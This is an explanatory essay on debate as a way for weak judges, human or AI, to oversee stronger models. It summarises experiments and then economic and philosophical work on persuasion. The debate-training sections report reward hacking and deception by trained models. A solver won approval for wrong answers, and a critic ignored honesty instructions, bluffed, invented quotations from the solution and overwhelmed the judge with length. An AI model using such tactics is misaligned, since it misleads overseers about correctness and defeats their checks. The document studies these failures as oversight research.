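When speakers are far more capable than the judge, truth's advantage in debate tends to shrink, and on one set of expert-level questions it disappeared. An opponent still helps if it is better than the judge at spotting mistakes and the judge checks its claims. If developers train a lone speaker to persuade a weaker judge, it soon learns to exploit the judge's errors. Adding an opponent can prevent this, but the opponent also learns to exploit the judge, and in a 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind, researchers had to limit how much the opponent could write.

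Nearly all of this evidence comes from AI judges. Researchers can use them to run thousands of debates and can create an ability gap by choosing a weaker model as the judge, but AI judges may have different weaknesses from people.

### Weak models judging strong ones

Debate helped human judges most when the debaters could quote from a story that the judge hadn't read. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate also helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. They used nine sets of two-answer questions. In three sets, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the weaker judges were Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5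 and Gemma 7B.

When the article was hidden from the judges, debate made all of them except Gemma 7B, the weakest, more accurate than they were alone. The judges did better still when they could read the article. On written questions with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after a debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B did worse, as did a judge that was a copy of the debaters' own model. All these models are weak by 2026 standards, so the contrast between hidden and visible evidence matters more than the size of any one effect.

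Truth did have an advantage in these debates. Kenton and colleagues gave each debater two Elo ratings, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong ones. Under this chess rating system, a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games for every one lost. Every debater was rated higher when defending right answers. Unlike in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, this advantage didn't clearly grow as the debaters became more skilled. The judge for these ratings was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could work out many of the answers unaided, so part of the advantage may reflect what the judge already knew.

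Outside an experiment, developers would seldom tell a system to defend a wrong answer, so Kenton and colleagues also tested speakers that argued for the answer they chose themselves. On written questions where the judge could see everything the speaker saw, the speaker's choice was right 84% of the time. A lone consultant convinced the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at noticing wrong answers but somewhat more likely to reject right ones.

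These two effects can cancel out. Suppose an opponent raises the judge's accuracy from 15% to 45% when the speaker is wrong and lowers it from 90% to 84% when the speaker is right. If the speaker is right 84% of the time, the judge's overall accuracy is 78% with or without the opponent. Debate would still be useful if approving a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

### When does a critic help?

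*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, tries to explain why debate helps some judges and not others. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. Another copy of the model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Nothing was hidden from the judge, and neither debater had to defend a position it thought was false. The researchers compared debate with a consultancy, in which the first model argued for its solution without a critic.

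They scored the judges with *macro-F1*, a measure that penalises a judge for approving everything. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who approves all 100 has an accuracy of 70% without catching a single mistake. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones, each given by

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

For correct solutions, a hit is a correct solution the judge approves, a miss is one the judge rejects, and a false alarm is an incorrect solution the judge approves. For incorrect solutions, a hit is an incorrect solution the judge rejects. The judge who approves everything has an F1 of 0.82 on correct solutions and 0 on incorrect ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.41. A judge who approves 60 of the 70 correct solutions and 10 of the 30 incorrect ones is only ten points more accurate, at 80%, but has a macro-F1 of 0.76.

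The table shows how many percentage points a critic added to macro-F1. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
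| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic clearly helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the last two. In the first three, the critic was better than the unassisted judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. With the critic's help, these judges came within three points of the critic's own score. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic said.

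The critic helped when it was better than the judge at checking solutions. Models are usually better at checking a solution than at producing one, but the size of that gap didn't predict where the critic would help. The gap was large in all five pairings, including the two where the critic didn't help.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions also failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more. A simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain for the larger Qwen pair from 14.0 points to 7.3.

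Judges improved mainly because the critic lowered the share of wrong solutions they approved by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct ones about as often as before. Fewer wrong approvals are useful for training, because approving a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without further rounds of rebuttal in 94–99% of cases.

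These critics were free to agree with a correct solution. The experiment shows that a weak judge can benefit from a more capable adviser with no assigned side. It doesn't show that the judge could resist an equally capable adviser that tried to mislead it.

### Judges far below the experts

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) aims to estimate how well supervision works as the ability gap widens. The researchers had models of different strengths compete in four games, including debate before an AI judge. More capable judges did better on most of the question sets, but more capable debaters did not make the judge's task noticeably harder, probably because both debaters improve together and neither gains an advantage.

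Engels and colleagues extended these trends to a system rated 400 Elo points above its most capable trusted overseer. They allowed for a chain of supervision, in which the overseer checks a slightly stronger model and that model checks a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed. The estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games.

This comparison makes debate look better than it is, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, while a player who acts at random almost never wins the other games. The estimate for debate is less than two percentage points better than guessing.

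*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found about the same accuracy in actual debates. It used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models had independently given different answers, one of them right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, were right about 20% of the time on their own and 49.2% of the time after the two models debated. Picking one of the two models' answers at random would have given 50%, so truth had no advantage.

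A lack of skill among those arguing for the true answer doesn't explain this. In each pair of experts, one was right on about 65% of the questions, and a judge who ignored the arguments and always sided with that expert would have scored 64.6%. If that expert was also the better debater, truth should have won more often than not.

However, these questions were probably unusually hard to judge, because a question on which two strong models disagree is likely to have a plausible wrong answer. The results also ranged from 33% to 69%, depending on the questions and models. Debate did relatively better with a stronger judge, GPT-4, which fits the finding that an opponent helps only a judge who can check its claims.

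The judges did better, at 57.0%, when the experts made their cases without replying to each other. They did best, at 62.1%, when Jiang and colleagues told the experts to look for the source of their disagreement and let them change their minds. The experts then agreed at least 96% of the time, and the judges almost always accepted their shared answer. This takes the decision away from the weak judges, but they then offer almost no protection if the experts agree on a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest.

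### Does a speaker argue better for what it believes?

The mistaken expert in those debates wasn't lying, because it was defending an answer it had reached by itself. In a 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues tested whether models argue better for positions they hold. They asked four models 300 moral and other contested questions, several times and in different wordings, and kept the 145 on which every model answered consistently. The models then debated both sides of these questions before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

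All four models were more persuasive when they defended the position they held. But when another model, GPT-5, compared a debater's arguments for opposite sides, it more often preferred the one for the side the debater had rejected. It rated those arguments clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's own view may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people.

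Another possible explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' opinions, which would make them win more often when sincere, even if they argued better for the other side. In repeated debates on the same question, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. The questions had no ground truth, so the experiment can't show how sincerity affects truth's advantage.

The models also adapted to their audience, though they had not been trained on the judge's verdicts. When Carro and colleagues described a judge who held the opposite opinion to a model's and let the model choose which side to argue, it often chose the judge's side over its own.

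### Training for the judge's approval

Instructing a model to be persuasive draws only on methods it has already learned. Training it on a judge's verdicts can teach it new ones, so if the judge has a consistent weakness, the model will probably learn to exploit it.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training on human feedback can encourage answers that are convincing but factually flawed. Such training has no opponent to point out the flaws. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) cite the study in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* as evidence of this problem with human judges.

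Having two copies of a model argue against each other during training might help. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael, reports that judges became more accurate when debaters trained this way. Earlier attempts to train debaters had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. The debaters argued about the QuALITY stories and had to defend a wrong answer half the time. A developer training a model for real use also needs to know whether the model's own answers improve.

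### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues addressed that question in 2026 with competition mathematics problems. A model called Alice wrote a solution, and Bob, the same model with different instructions, wrote a critique. Both could reason privately before writing. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both texts and decided whether Alice's final answer was right. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The larger model used for Alice and Bob started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge.

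The researchers asked the judge for eight independent verdicts on each solution and rewarded each player with its share of them. If six verdicts favoured Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Training improved both players, but the judge stayed the same. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

For comparison, they trained Alice without Bob, using only the judge's verdict on her solution. In another run, they replaced the judge with the answer key to see how well Alice could do with perfect feedback. The table gives results on problems not used in training.

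| How Alice trained | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, before the judge | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising |
| Against Bob, before the judge | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Alone, with the answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Without an opponent, Alice first learned to solve more problems, then learned to win approval for wrong answers. She wrote with more authority and presented her answer as if the judge had already accepted it. The judge's assessments of her work shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Its verdicts also became a steadily worse guide to whether she was right.

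With Bob present, the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer, but peak accuracy improved by only 2.1 percentage points, about 45% of the gap between training alone with the judge and training with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they note that this figure overstates the certainty because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

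Stable accuracy after the peak matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key sees only the judge's rising approval and cannot tell when accuracy starts to fall. A developer with an answer key could stop training at the peak, but would not need the judge.

### Why Bob needed a word limit

These results depended on keeping Bob's critiques short. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour long critiques. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's summary of the research, which shares its title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The researchers prevented this by penalising Bob for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think that a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict it.

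In those early runs, Bob won whether Alice was right or wrong, so the attacker had an advantage, which isn't quite the same as falsehood having one. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that he could read her solution and tailor his critique to it, while she had to write something that would survive any attack. But since Alice could already solve many of the problems, Bob must often have persuaded the judge to reject a correct solution.

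Instructions to be honest didn't change what Bob learned. In one version, his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious errors. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did, because he got a higher reward when she lost. He pointed out steps she had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems and used bold text and emphatic language.

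Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some of this because they plan to keep only Alice's first answer after training. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case for a client, whether or not the client is guilty. Dishonest critiques needn't stop Alice from improving, as long as correct solutions win more often than wrong ones. If the judge approved 20% of her correct solutions and 5% of her wrong ones, she would lose most debates, but a correct solution would still give her a better chance of winning.

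The word limit stops Bob from overwhelming the judge, but it may also stop him from explaining a subtle mistake. Judges who need the longest explanations are probably also the easiest to overwhelm, and a fixed limit can't both protect these judges and leave room for the explanations they need.

Kenton and colleagues tested debate with a less capable judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then relied heavily on bluffing, including inventing quotations from Alice's solution, and easily swayed the judge. Letting Alice reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and raised her accuracy almost to the level she had reached against Bob with the normal judge. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference. Elasky and colleagues also found rebuttals unnecessary, but their critics had no reason to bluff.

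### Is truth or persuasion easier to learn?

Part of the 2026 experiment suggests that honesty can be the easier way for a model to win. The researchers told Alice to give wrong answers on purpose. She did so at first, but training on the judge's verdicts gradually overrode the instruction, and her accuracy reached about the same peak as before. Kenton and colleagues think solving the problem was an easier way to win approval than defending an error. The advantage didn't last when she had no opponent, because she later learned to win approval for wrong answers. An instruction to deceive may also be easier to train away than a habit of deception that a model has already learned.

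Skill at exploiting the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. Alice earned noticeably higher rewards on familiar problems than on new ones when she trained with the answer key, but this gap was much smaller when she trained with the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weakness may be the same from one problem to the next, while mathematical knowledge applies more narrowly. If so, a model might learn to exploit a judge from a few examples and then do it on every problem.

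Kenton and colleagues also tested whether Bob could learn to persuade the judge of the truth. They stopped training Alice and used the answer key to reward Bob. In one version, Bob only had to say whether Alice's solution was correct, and he learned to do this well. In the other, he had to persuade the judge to reach the correct verdict, supporting Alice when she was right and opposing her when she was wrong, and he improved only slowly. The researchers conclude that learning to convince the judge of the truth is considerably harder than learning to attack a solution by pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots.

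The rewards in these versions measured different tasks, so their learning curves don't show exactly how much harder it was. But Bob could evidently learn to recognise a correct solution, so ignorance wasn't his main problem. The judge may have been too inconsistent for him to learn what worked, or its first judgment may have been too hard to change. In debate theory, an honest speaker who knows where the error is can win by pointing to it, but this judge often didn't respond as the theory requires.

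### Does the critic need training too?

Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to defeat it with spurious objections. The judge became *easier* to exploit as training went on. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in that experiment could already solve most of its problems at the start, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by restricting its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues' own model had more to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions. But their early runs without a word limit failed in much the same way, so the rules may explain the different results as much as the difficulty of the problems does.

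In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment studied the critic's role without training any models. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model judged every combination, at a total cost of about $500 per problem. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if each player sampled several attempts and used the one most likely to win. Choosing the best of many attempts imitates the pressure of training, although it can't produce a trick the model would never have tried.

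With no critic, choosing the solution the judge liked best lowered accuracy on programming problems but raised it by about 20 points on visual puzzles. Adding a critic removed the loss on programming problems, but it made almost no difference whether the critic used its first critique or the most damaging one it could find. Adding a rebuttal helped with programming and puzzles but hurt in formal mathematics.

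If this result held in real training, developers could get most of the benefit from an ordinary critic without teaching it to exploit the judge. But in preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that didn't train alongside Alice was no better than no critic. The results may differ because of how heavily the solver was optimized. An unchanging critic might be enough when the solver picks the best of ten or twenty attempts, but fail when the solver has thousands of chances to learn what the critic misses.

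Arcadia Alignment used only 28 problems in its main experiment and didn't let the critics reason privately, so it may also have underestimated what a better critic could do. To settle the question, researchers would have to train solvers against both fixed and improving critics, keeping the problems, judge and length of training the same.

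## What can a listener do when an argument cannot be checked?

A listener who can't check an argument can assume the worst about whatever the speaker leaves out, accept the story that best fits the known facts, judge the speakers instead of their arguments, refuse to be persuaded, or have someone or something else check the argument. Each policy works in some conditions and fails badly in others. The most reliable is to have a computer program check a formal proof, which lets people trust arguments they could never follow. But outside mathematics, few arguments come in a form that a program can check.

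### Assume the worst about what is left unsaid

Suppose a seller knows the quality of a product, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. A buyer will pay a dollar for each point of quality they expect the product to have on average. The seller has a certificate stating the quality, and can show or hide it but can't forge it.

If every seller hid the certificate, the buyer would pay the average, $5.50. Sellers with a grade of 6 or more would then do better by showing theirs. That leaves grades 1 to 5 hidden, with an average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 also show their certificates. The remaining grades average 2, so sellers with a 3 show theirs. The average then falls to 1.5, and sellers with a 2 do the same. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain, so the buyer can treat a hidden certificate as a 1.

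Economists call this process *unravelling*. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a general version for a salesman who may conceal any of his data about a product but not misreport it. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom suggests that product demonstrations or truth-in-advertising laws might keep the salesman from lying.

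A buyer needs to know what to ask for, but doesn't need technical knowledge or an opposing speaker. Someone who has never heard of a safety test won't notice that its result is missing. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between speakers may be unnecessary when the listener is sophisticated and knows which facts matter and what the speakers want. When the listener lacks this knowledge, competition isn't generally enough to bring out all the relevant facts. It helps more if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed, because a rival who knows about the safety test then has a reason to mention it.

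The buyer must also be able to tell that the seller is hiding something. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* explains that unravelling stops when the listener isn't sure whether the speaker knows the facts. Suppose half of all sellers have never had their products graded, and the buyer can't tell which ones, so a silent seller may simply have no certificate. Sellers with grades of 5 or more still show their certificates, but those with grades of 1 to 4 can stay silent and pass as ungraded. The buyer pays about $4.60 to anyone who stays silent, although the products of sellers hiding a certificate are worth only $2.50 on average.

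Omissions are even harder to interpret when the speaker has more facts than the listener can take in. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. How strongly the reported facts indicate quality depends on how many the salesman had to choose from. Suppose each fact about a good product has a 50% chance of being favourable, and each fact about a bad product has a 20% chance. If there are only five facts, a salesman with a good product can find three favourable ones half the time, and one with a bad product only 6% of the time, so seeing three is strong evidence of quality. If there are a hundred facts, both can almost always find three, so the buyer learns almost nothing from seeing them.

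Real listeners don't seem to allow enough for an advocate's ability to select true facts that favour one side. The chatbot that Costello and colleagues restricted to true statements still moved people towards conspiracy theories. Its listeners would have done better to ask how many suspicious-looking facts a well-read advocate could collect about any famous event.

Everything so far depends on certificates that nobody can forge. Without them, every seller would claim a 10, and the buyer would ignore the claims and pay $5.50. Economists call statements that cost nothing to make and that nobody can verify *cheap talk*. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still convey something if the speaker and listener want roughly the same thing, but that the speaker reveals only which range the truth lies in.

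Suppose a car needs between 0 and 100 hours of repairs, with every amount equally likely. The owner wants to pay only for what it needs, and the mechanic wants to sell ten hours more. If the owner believed exact figures, the mechanic would add ten to each, so exact figures can't be trusted. But the mechanic can truthfully say whether the car needs less or more than 30 hours. The owner then buys the middle of the range, which is 15 hours or 65. If the car needs exactly 30 hours, the mechanic would like to sell 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The mechanic therefore has no reason to lie when the car needs less or more than 30. If the mechanic wanted to sell at least 25 extra hours, no such dividing point would exist and the owner would learn nothing. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, when the two sides' interests are completely opposed, the listener does no better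 than if the speaker had babbled.

Debaters whose claims nobody can check are in much the same position as the sellers without certificates. Whatever rule the judge uses to pick a winner, a liar can give the same speech an honest debater would have given if the liar's answer were true, so being right gives no advantage if lying carries no penalty. An opponent can replace most of the judge's checking, but the judge still has to be able to check something.

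*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats speakers who can't lie and speakers who can lie freely as the ends of a continuum. Most speakers fall in between, because a lie may bring a fine, damage their reputation or take effort to keep consistent. Assuming the worst about what a speaker leaves out makes sense when the speaker can hardly lie, but as lying gets easier, the listener also has to doubt what the speaker does say.

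### Accept the story that fits best

Listeners often choose between explanations by asking which one accounts for more of the facts. This goes wrong when a speaker can make up the explanation after seeing the facts.

Suppose a stranger tosses a coin ten times and gets five heads followed by five tails. An accuser says that the stranger used a two-headed coin and switched it for a two-tailed one after the fifth toss. That exact sequence was certain if the accuser is right, but had a probability of 1/1,024 if the coin was fair. The accusation therefore makes the sequence 1,024 times more probable than the innocent explanation does.

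But there are 1,024 possible sequences, and the accuser could have invented a trick to fit any of them. Suppose a listener thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance the stranger would cheat, and had no reason to expect one sequence from a cheat more than another. The chance of this particular trick was then only 10% of 1/1,024. After the ten tosses, the chance that the stranger cheated is still 10%. (Five heads and then five tails is neater than most sequences, so a little extra suspicion might be reasonable.)

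A listener who goes by fit reaches a very different conclusion. According to the accuser, a cheat was certain to produce this sequence, while an honest stranger had a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. With a 10% prior chance of cheating, the probability of the tosses under the accuser's account is about 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,024, or roughly 10%. If the coin was fair whoever tossed it, the probability is about 0.1%. A listener who adopts the accuser's account because it fits better will become 99% sure that the stranger cheated.

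*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) presents a theory of persuasion built around listeners like this one. Speakers offer interpretations of facts the listener already has, rather than new facts, and the listener finds an interpretation more compelling when it explains those facts better.

In this theory, a speaker faces a trade-off between fitting the facts and changing the listener's mind. If an interpretation raises the listener's belief in a conclusion from *p* to *q*, Bayes' rule implies that the probability it gives the facts can't be higher than *p*/*q*. An interpretation that takes someone from 10% to 99% can therefore give the facts a probability of at most about 10%, while one that takes someone from 10% to 20% can give them a probability of up to 50%. An interpretation that fits perfectly, making the facts certain whether or not the conclusion is true,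 can't change the listener's belief at all.

This limit gives little protection when the true explanation fits the evidence poorly. If the coin is fair, the tosses had a probability of only 0.1%, so the accuser can offer an explanation that fits a hundred times better and leave the listener almost certain of it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that listeners who have heard the true explanation can be most misled when it fits poorly. A poor fit is likely whenever chance played a part in what happened. The true explanations of a disease cluster, an investor's run of good years or a close election all include a lot of luck, and someone can always offer an explanation that leaves luck out.

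Adding an opponent helps in one way, by giving the listener a rival explanation. The stranger's defender could reply that somebody had left two trick coins on the table and that anyone asked to toss would have used them in that order. The sequence would then have been certain whether or not the stranger is a cheat, so this story fits it even better than the accusation does. A listener who accepts the story goes back to a 10% suspicion, which happens to be correct, although the defender's story is as false as the accuser's.

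But the same reply would work if the stranger really had cheated and there was good evidence of it. Suppose a witness saw the stranger's hand go into a pocket after the fifth toss. The defender says that the stranger has a nervous habit of doing that every few minutes, so the witness would have seen it whether or not the stranger cheated. Schwartzstein and Sunderam found that competition between speakers tends to neutralise the data in this way, because it pushes them towards explanations that fit the data so well that listeners barely change their beliefs. Competition can stop listeners being talked into something absurd, but it also neutralises evidence that should have changed their minds. They end up believing roughly what they believed before, which is a good result only if those beliefs were already close to the truth.

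Schwartzstein and Sunderam also found that a speaker with several listeners is more persuasive when sending each one a private, tailored message. A chatbot can do this by using a different interpretation in every conversation, whereas a public speaker has to use the same one for everybody.

The listener's best protection is to ask for a prediction about facts that the speaker hasn't seen. If the stranger is still holding a two-tailed coin, the next five tosses will all be tails. A fair coin would do that only once in 32 attempts. Such a prediction is harder to arrange for a historical event, because the event is over, though documents may still turn up that neither side has read.

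### Judge the speakers

Someone choosing between two doctors who disagree usually can't assess their medical reasoning, but may be able to assess the doctors. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use when two apparent experts contradict each other:

- the arguments they give for their own views and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
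- what other experts think of their competence, including formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their record of being right in the past

Arguments can be useful even to someone who can't tell whether the premises are true. Goldman thinks that if one expert answers every point the other makes, and the other leaves several unanswered, a novice can reasonably take this as a sign that the first expert knows more. He warns that quick and smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more.

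Kenton and colleagues trained a long-winded critic that often beat correct solutions, which is a reason to doubt even the unanswered points. An answer that only looks like a rebuttal is easy to produce, and Goldman's novice, by definition, can't tell it from a real one. Counting rebuttals is therefore safest when both experts are sincere and have had plenty of time to reply.

Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they reached their views more independently. Suppose each of two experts is right 80% of the time about questions that are equally likely to have either answer. If one of them endorses a claim, the listener should be 80% sure of it. If the other independently reached the same view, this rises to 94%. But if the second expert would have agreed with the first whatever the truth was, the figure stays at 80%, even after a thousand more such endorsements. Goldman gives the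 example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes.

Experts' agreement can count as evidence even if they haven't worked in isolation. If one scientist looks for flaws in another's argument, finds none and accepts the conclusion, this adds evidence because the second scientist might have found a flaw. The novice needs to know whether the second scientist would have been less likely to agree if the claim had been false. That can be hard to find out, since experts in one field have often learned from the same teachers.

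Credentials have a similar weakness, because the people who award them usually share the candidate's basic assumptions. A degree is good evidence of competence if the discipline is sound, but a discipline based on a mistake can also award degrees. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who criticized the mental health professions for having many credentials but little scientific evidence of the expertise they were supposed to certify. Jurors who turn to credentials when testimony gets too complex are relying on the discipline as much as on the witness.

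An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman describes a 1999 study of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the analyses sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove that the companies' researchers distorted their results, since companies may have paid mainly for studies of their most promising drugs. But a favourable conclusion is weaker evidence when a drug company sponsored the study. Knowing about interests is less helpful when both experts have them, or when a whole field exaggerates its results to attract funding.

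Goldman thinks experts' past records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can often judge these records because many claims that only an expert could assess when they were made become easy to check later. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe can look up and see. A patient can tell whether a treatment worked, and a driver can tell whether the car now starts. Once a novice has identified a few experts in this way, those experts can vouch for others whose claims are harder to test.

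Some experts never face this kind of test. A juror can't look up how often a witness has been right, and theories about the distant past may never produce a prediction that listeners can check. A dishonest speaker can also build a good record by telling the truth about claims that listeners will be able to check, while lying about the others. A record is better evidence when the speaker couldn't have known which claims anyone would check.

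Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgements under uncertainty aren't significantly more likely to be true than novices' are. If so, identifying the better expert may not help a novice find the right answer. This is more worrying for forecasts and diagnoses than for predictions of eclipses, and a good track record is evidence that a particular expert has overcome these biases.

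*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts Goldman's reasons why novices shouldn't try to settle a dispute between experts themselves, since experts have so much more training. But it argues that trying to decide which expert to believe won't reliably give a novice a better justified judgement. That leaves suspending judgement, which a patient who must choose between two operations can't do for long. Goldman calls his own conclusions "a cause for neither elation nor gloom".

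### Decline to be moved

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019, first published in 2013), Scott Alexander defends people who hear an argument they can't answer and still don't change their minds. As a young man, he read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky, who linked ancient myths to catastrophes in the solar system, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct, until replies to the rebuttals convinced him again that Velikovsky was right.

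Alexander got out of this by reading other eccentric historians. They also seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. The story of Noah's Flood couldn't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Since most of these theories had to be false, he concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history. He decided to accept what professors of archaeology believed and to ignore arguments against it, however convincing they sounded.

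He justifies this with Bayes' rule. If false arguments in some field sound as convincing as true ones, then how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence of whether it is true. The policy is strictly correct only if truth has no persuasive advantage. Suppose a particular listener would find 60% of the true arguments in a field convincing, and 50% of the false ones. Hearing a convincing argument should then multiply the odds of its conclusion by 1.2. A listener who thought the conclusion 5% likely should now think it about 6% likely. The change is so small that ignoring it would do almost no harm on any one occasion.

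A listener who refuses to budge ignores true arguments as well as false ones. Whether that makes sense depends on where the listener starts and how the arguments are presented. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who heard a single AI speaker became no more accurate, so they would have done no worse by keeping their original answers. Those who heard a debate did become more accurate. Most of them had begun with the wrong answer, and refusing to budge would have left them wrong. It makes more sense to stand firm against a lone speaker than against the better side in a debate, especially when the debaters can quote evidence that they can't fake.

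Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and reserves this policy for fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He thinks people with less education are right to use it more widely, because almost any skilled talker could otherwise persuade them of anything. But he notes that the policy protects whatever beliefs already sound normal to them, so people who believe in astrology can end up rejecting the claim that it doesn't work because that claim sounds strange.

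He also suggests that clever people may be at greater risk if they have never been talked into something foolish. He speculates that this may be why so many terrorists are well educated, often as engineers. Doctors are his example of the opposite attitude. People complain that doctors ignore exciting new studies, and also that between 50% and 90% of medical studies are wrong. If that many are wrong, doctors have good reason not to act on new ones right away. They wait for studies to be repeated and for institutions to review them, so true findings usually reach patients, but later.

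That works because somebody is reading the new studies. If everyone refused to be persuaded, nobody would discover that an accepted belief was wrong. Alexander accepts this and is glad that some people never learn the habit. He writes that they are more likely to become followers of Velikovsky, but that only they can find out that "something basic and unquestionable is wrong" and persuade others to consider it.

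### Delegate the checking

Alexander delegated ancient history to archaeologists, but a listener can sometimes delegate to a machine, and in mathematics the machine doesn't need expertise. A proof checker is a program that reads proofs written in a language with an exact grammar. It accepts a line only if the line is an axiom, a definition, a theorem it has already checked, or the result of applying one of a fixed set of rules to earlier lines. One rule, for instance, lets an author who has established "A" and "if A, then B" write "B". The program only compares symbols, so it applies the rule in the same way whether A is about whole numbers or about objects that only a dozen people in the world understand.

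Writing an argument as a formal proof removes what makes long arguments so hard to judge. Someone who samples a few steps will probably miss a single flaw, but a proof checker goes through every step, and a proof with a million steps only takes longer to check. Formal proof also defeats obfuscated arguments. Someone can claim that each part of such an argument is plausible, but they can't write out the small steps leading to a false conclusion, because at least one of them would break the rules.

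In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions that the proof came through Anthropic's Claude and is written for the proof checker Lean. A listener can accept the result without following the proof or trusting Claude, but does have to trust the core of Lean that applies the rules. This core is a fairly small program that has been used to check thousands of other proofs. Specialists can inspect it or run a proof through a second checker written by someone else.

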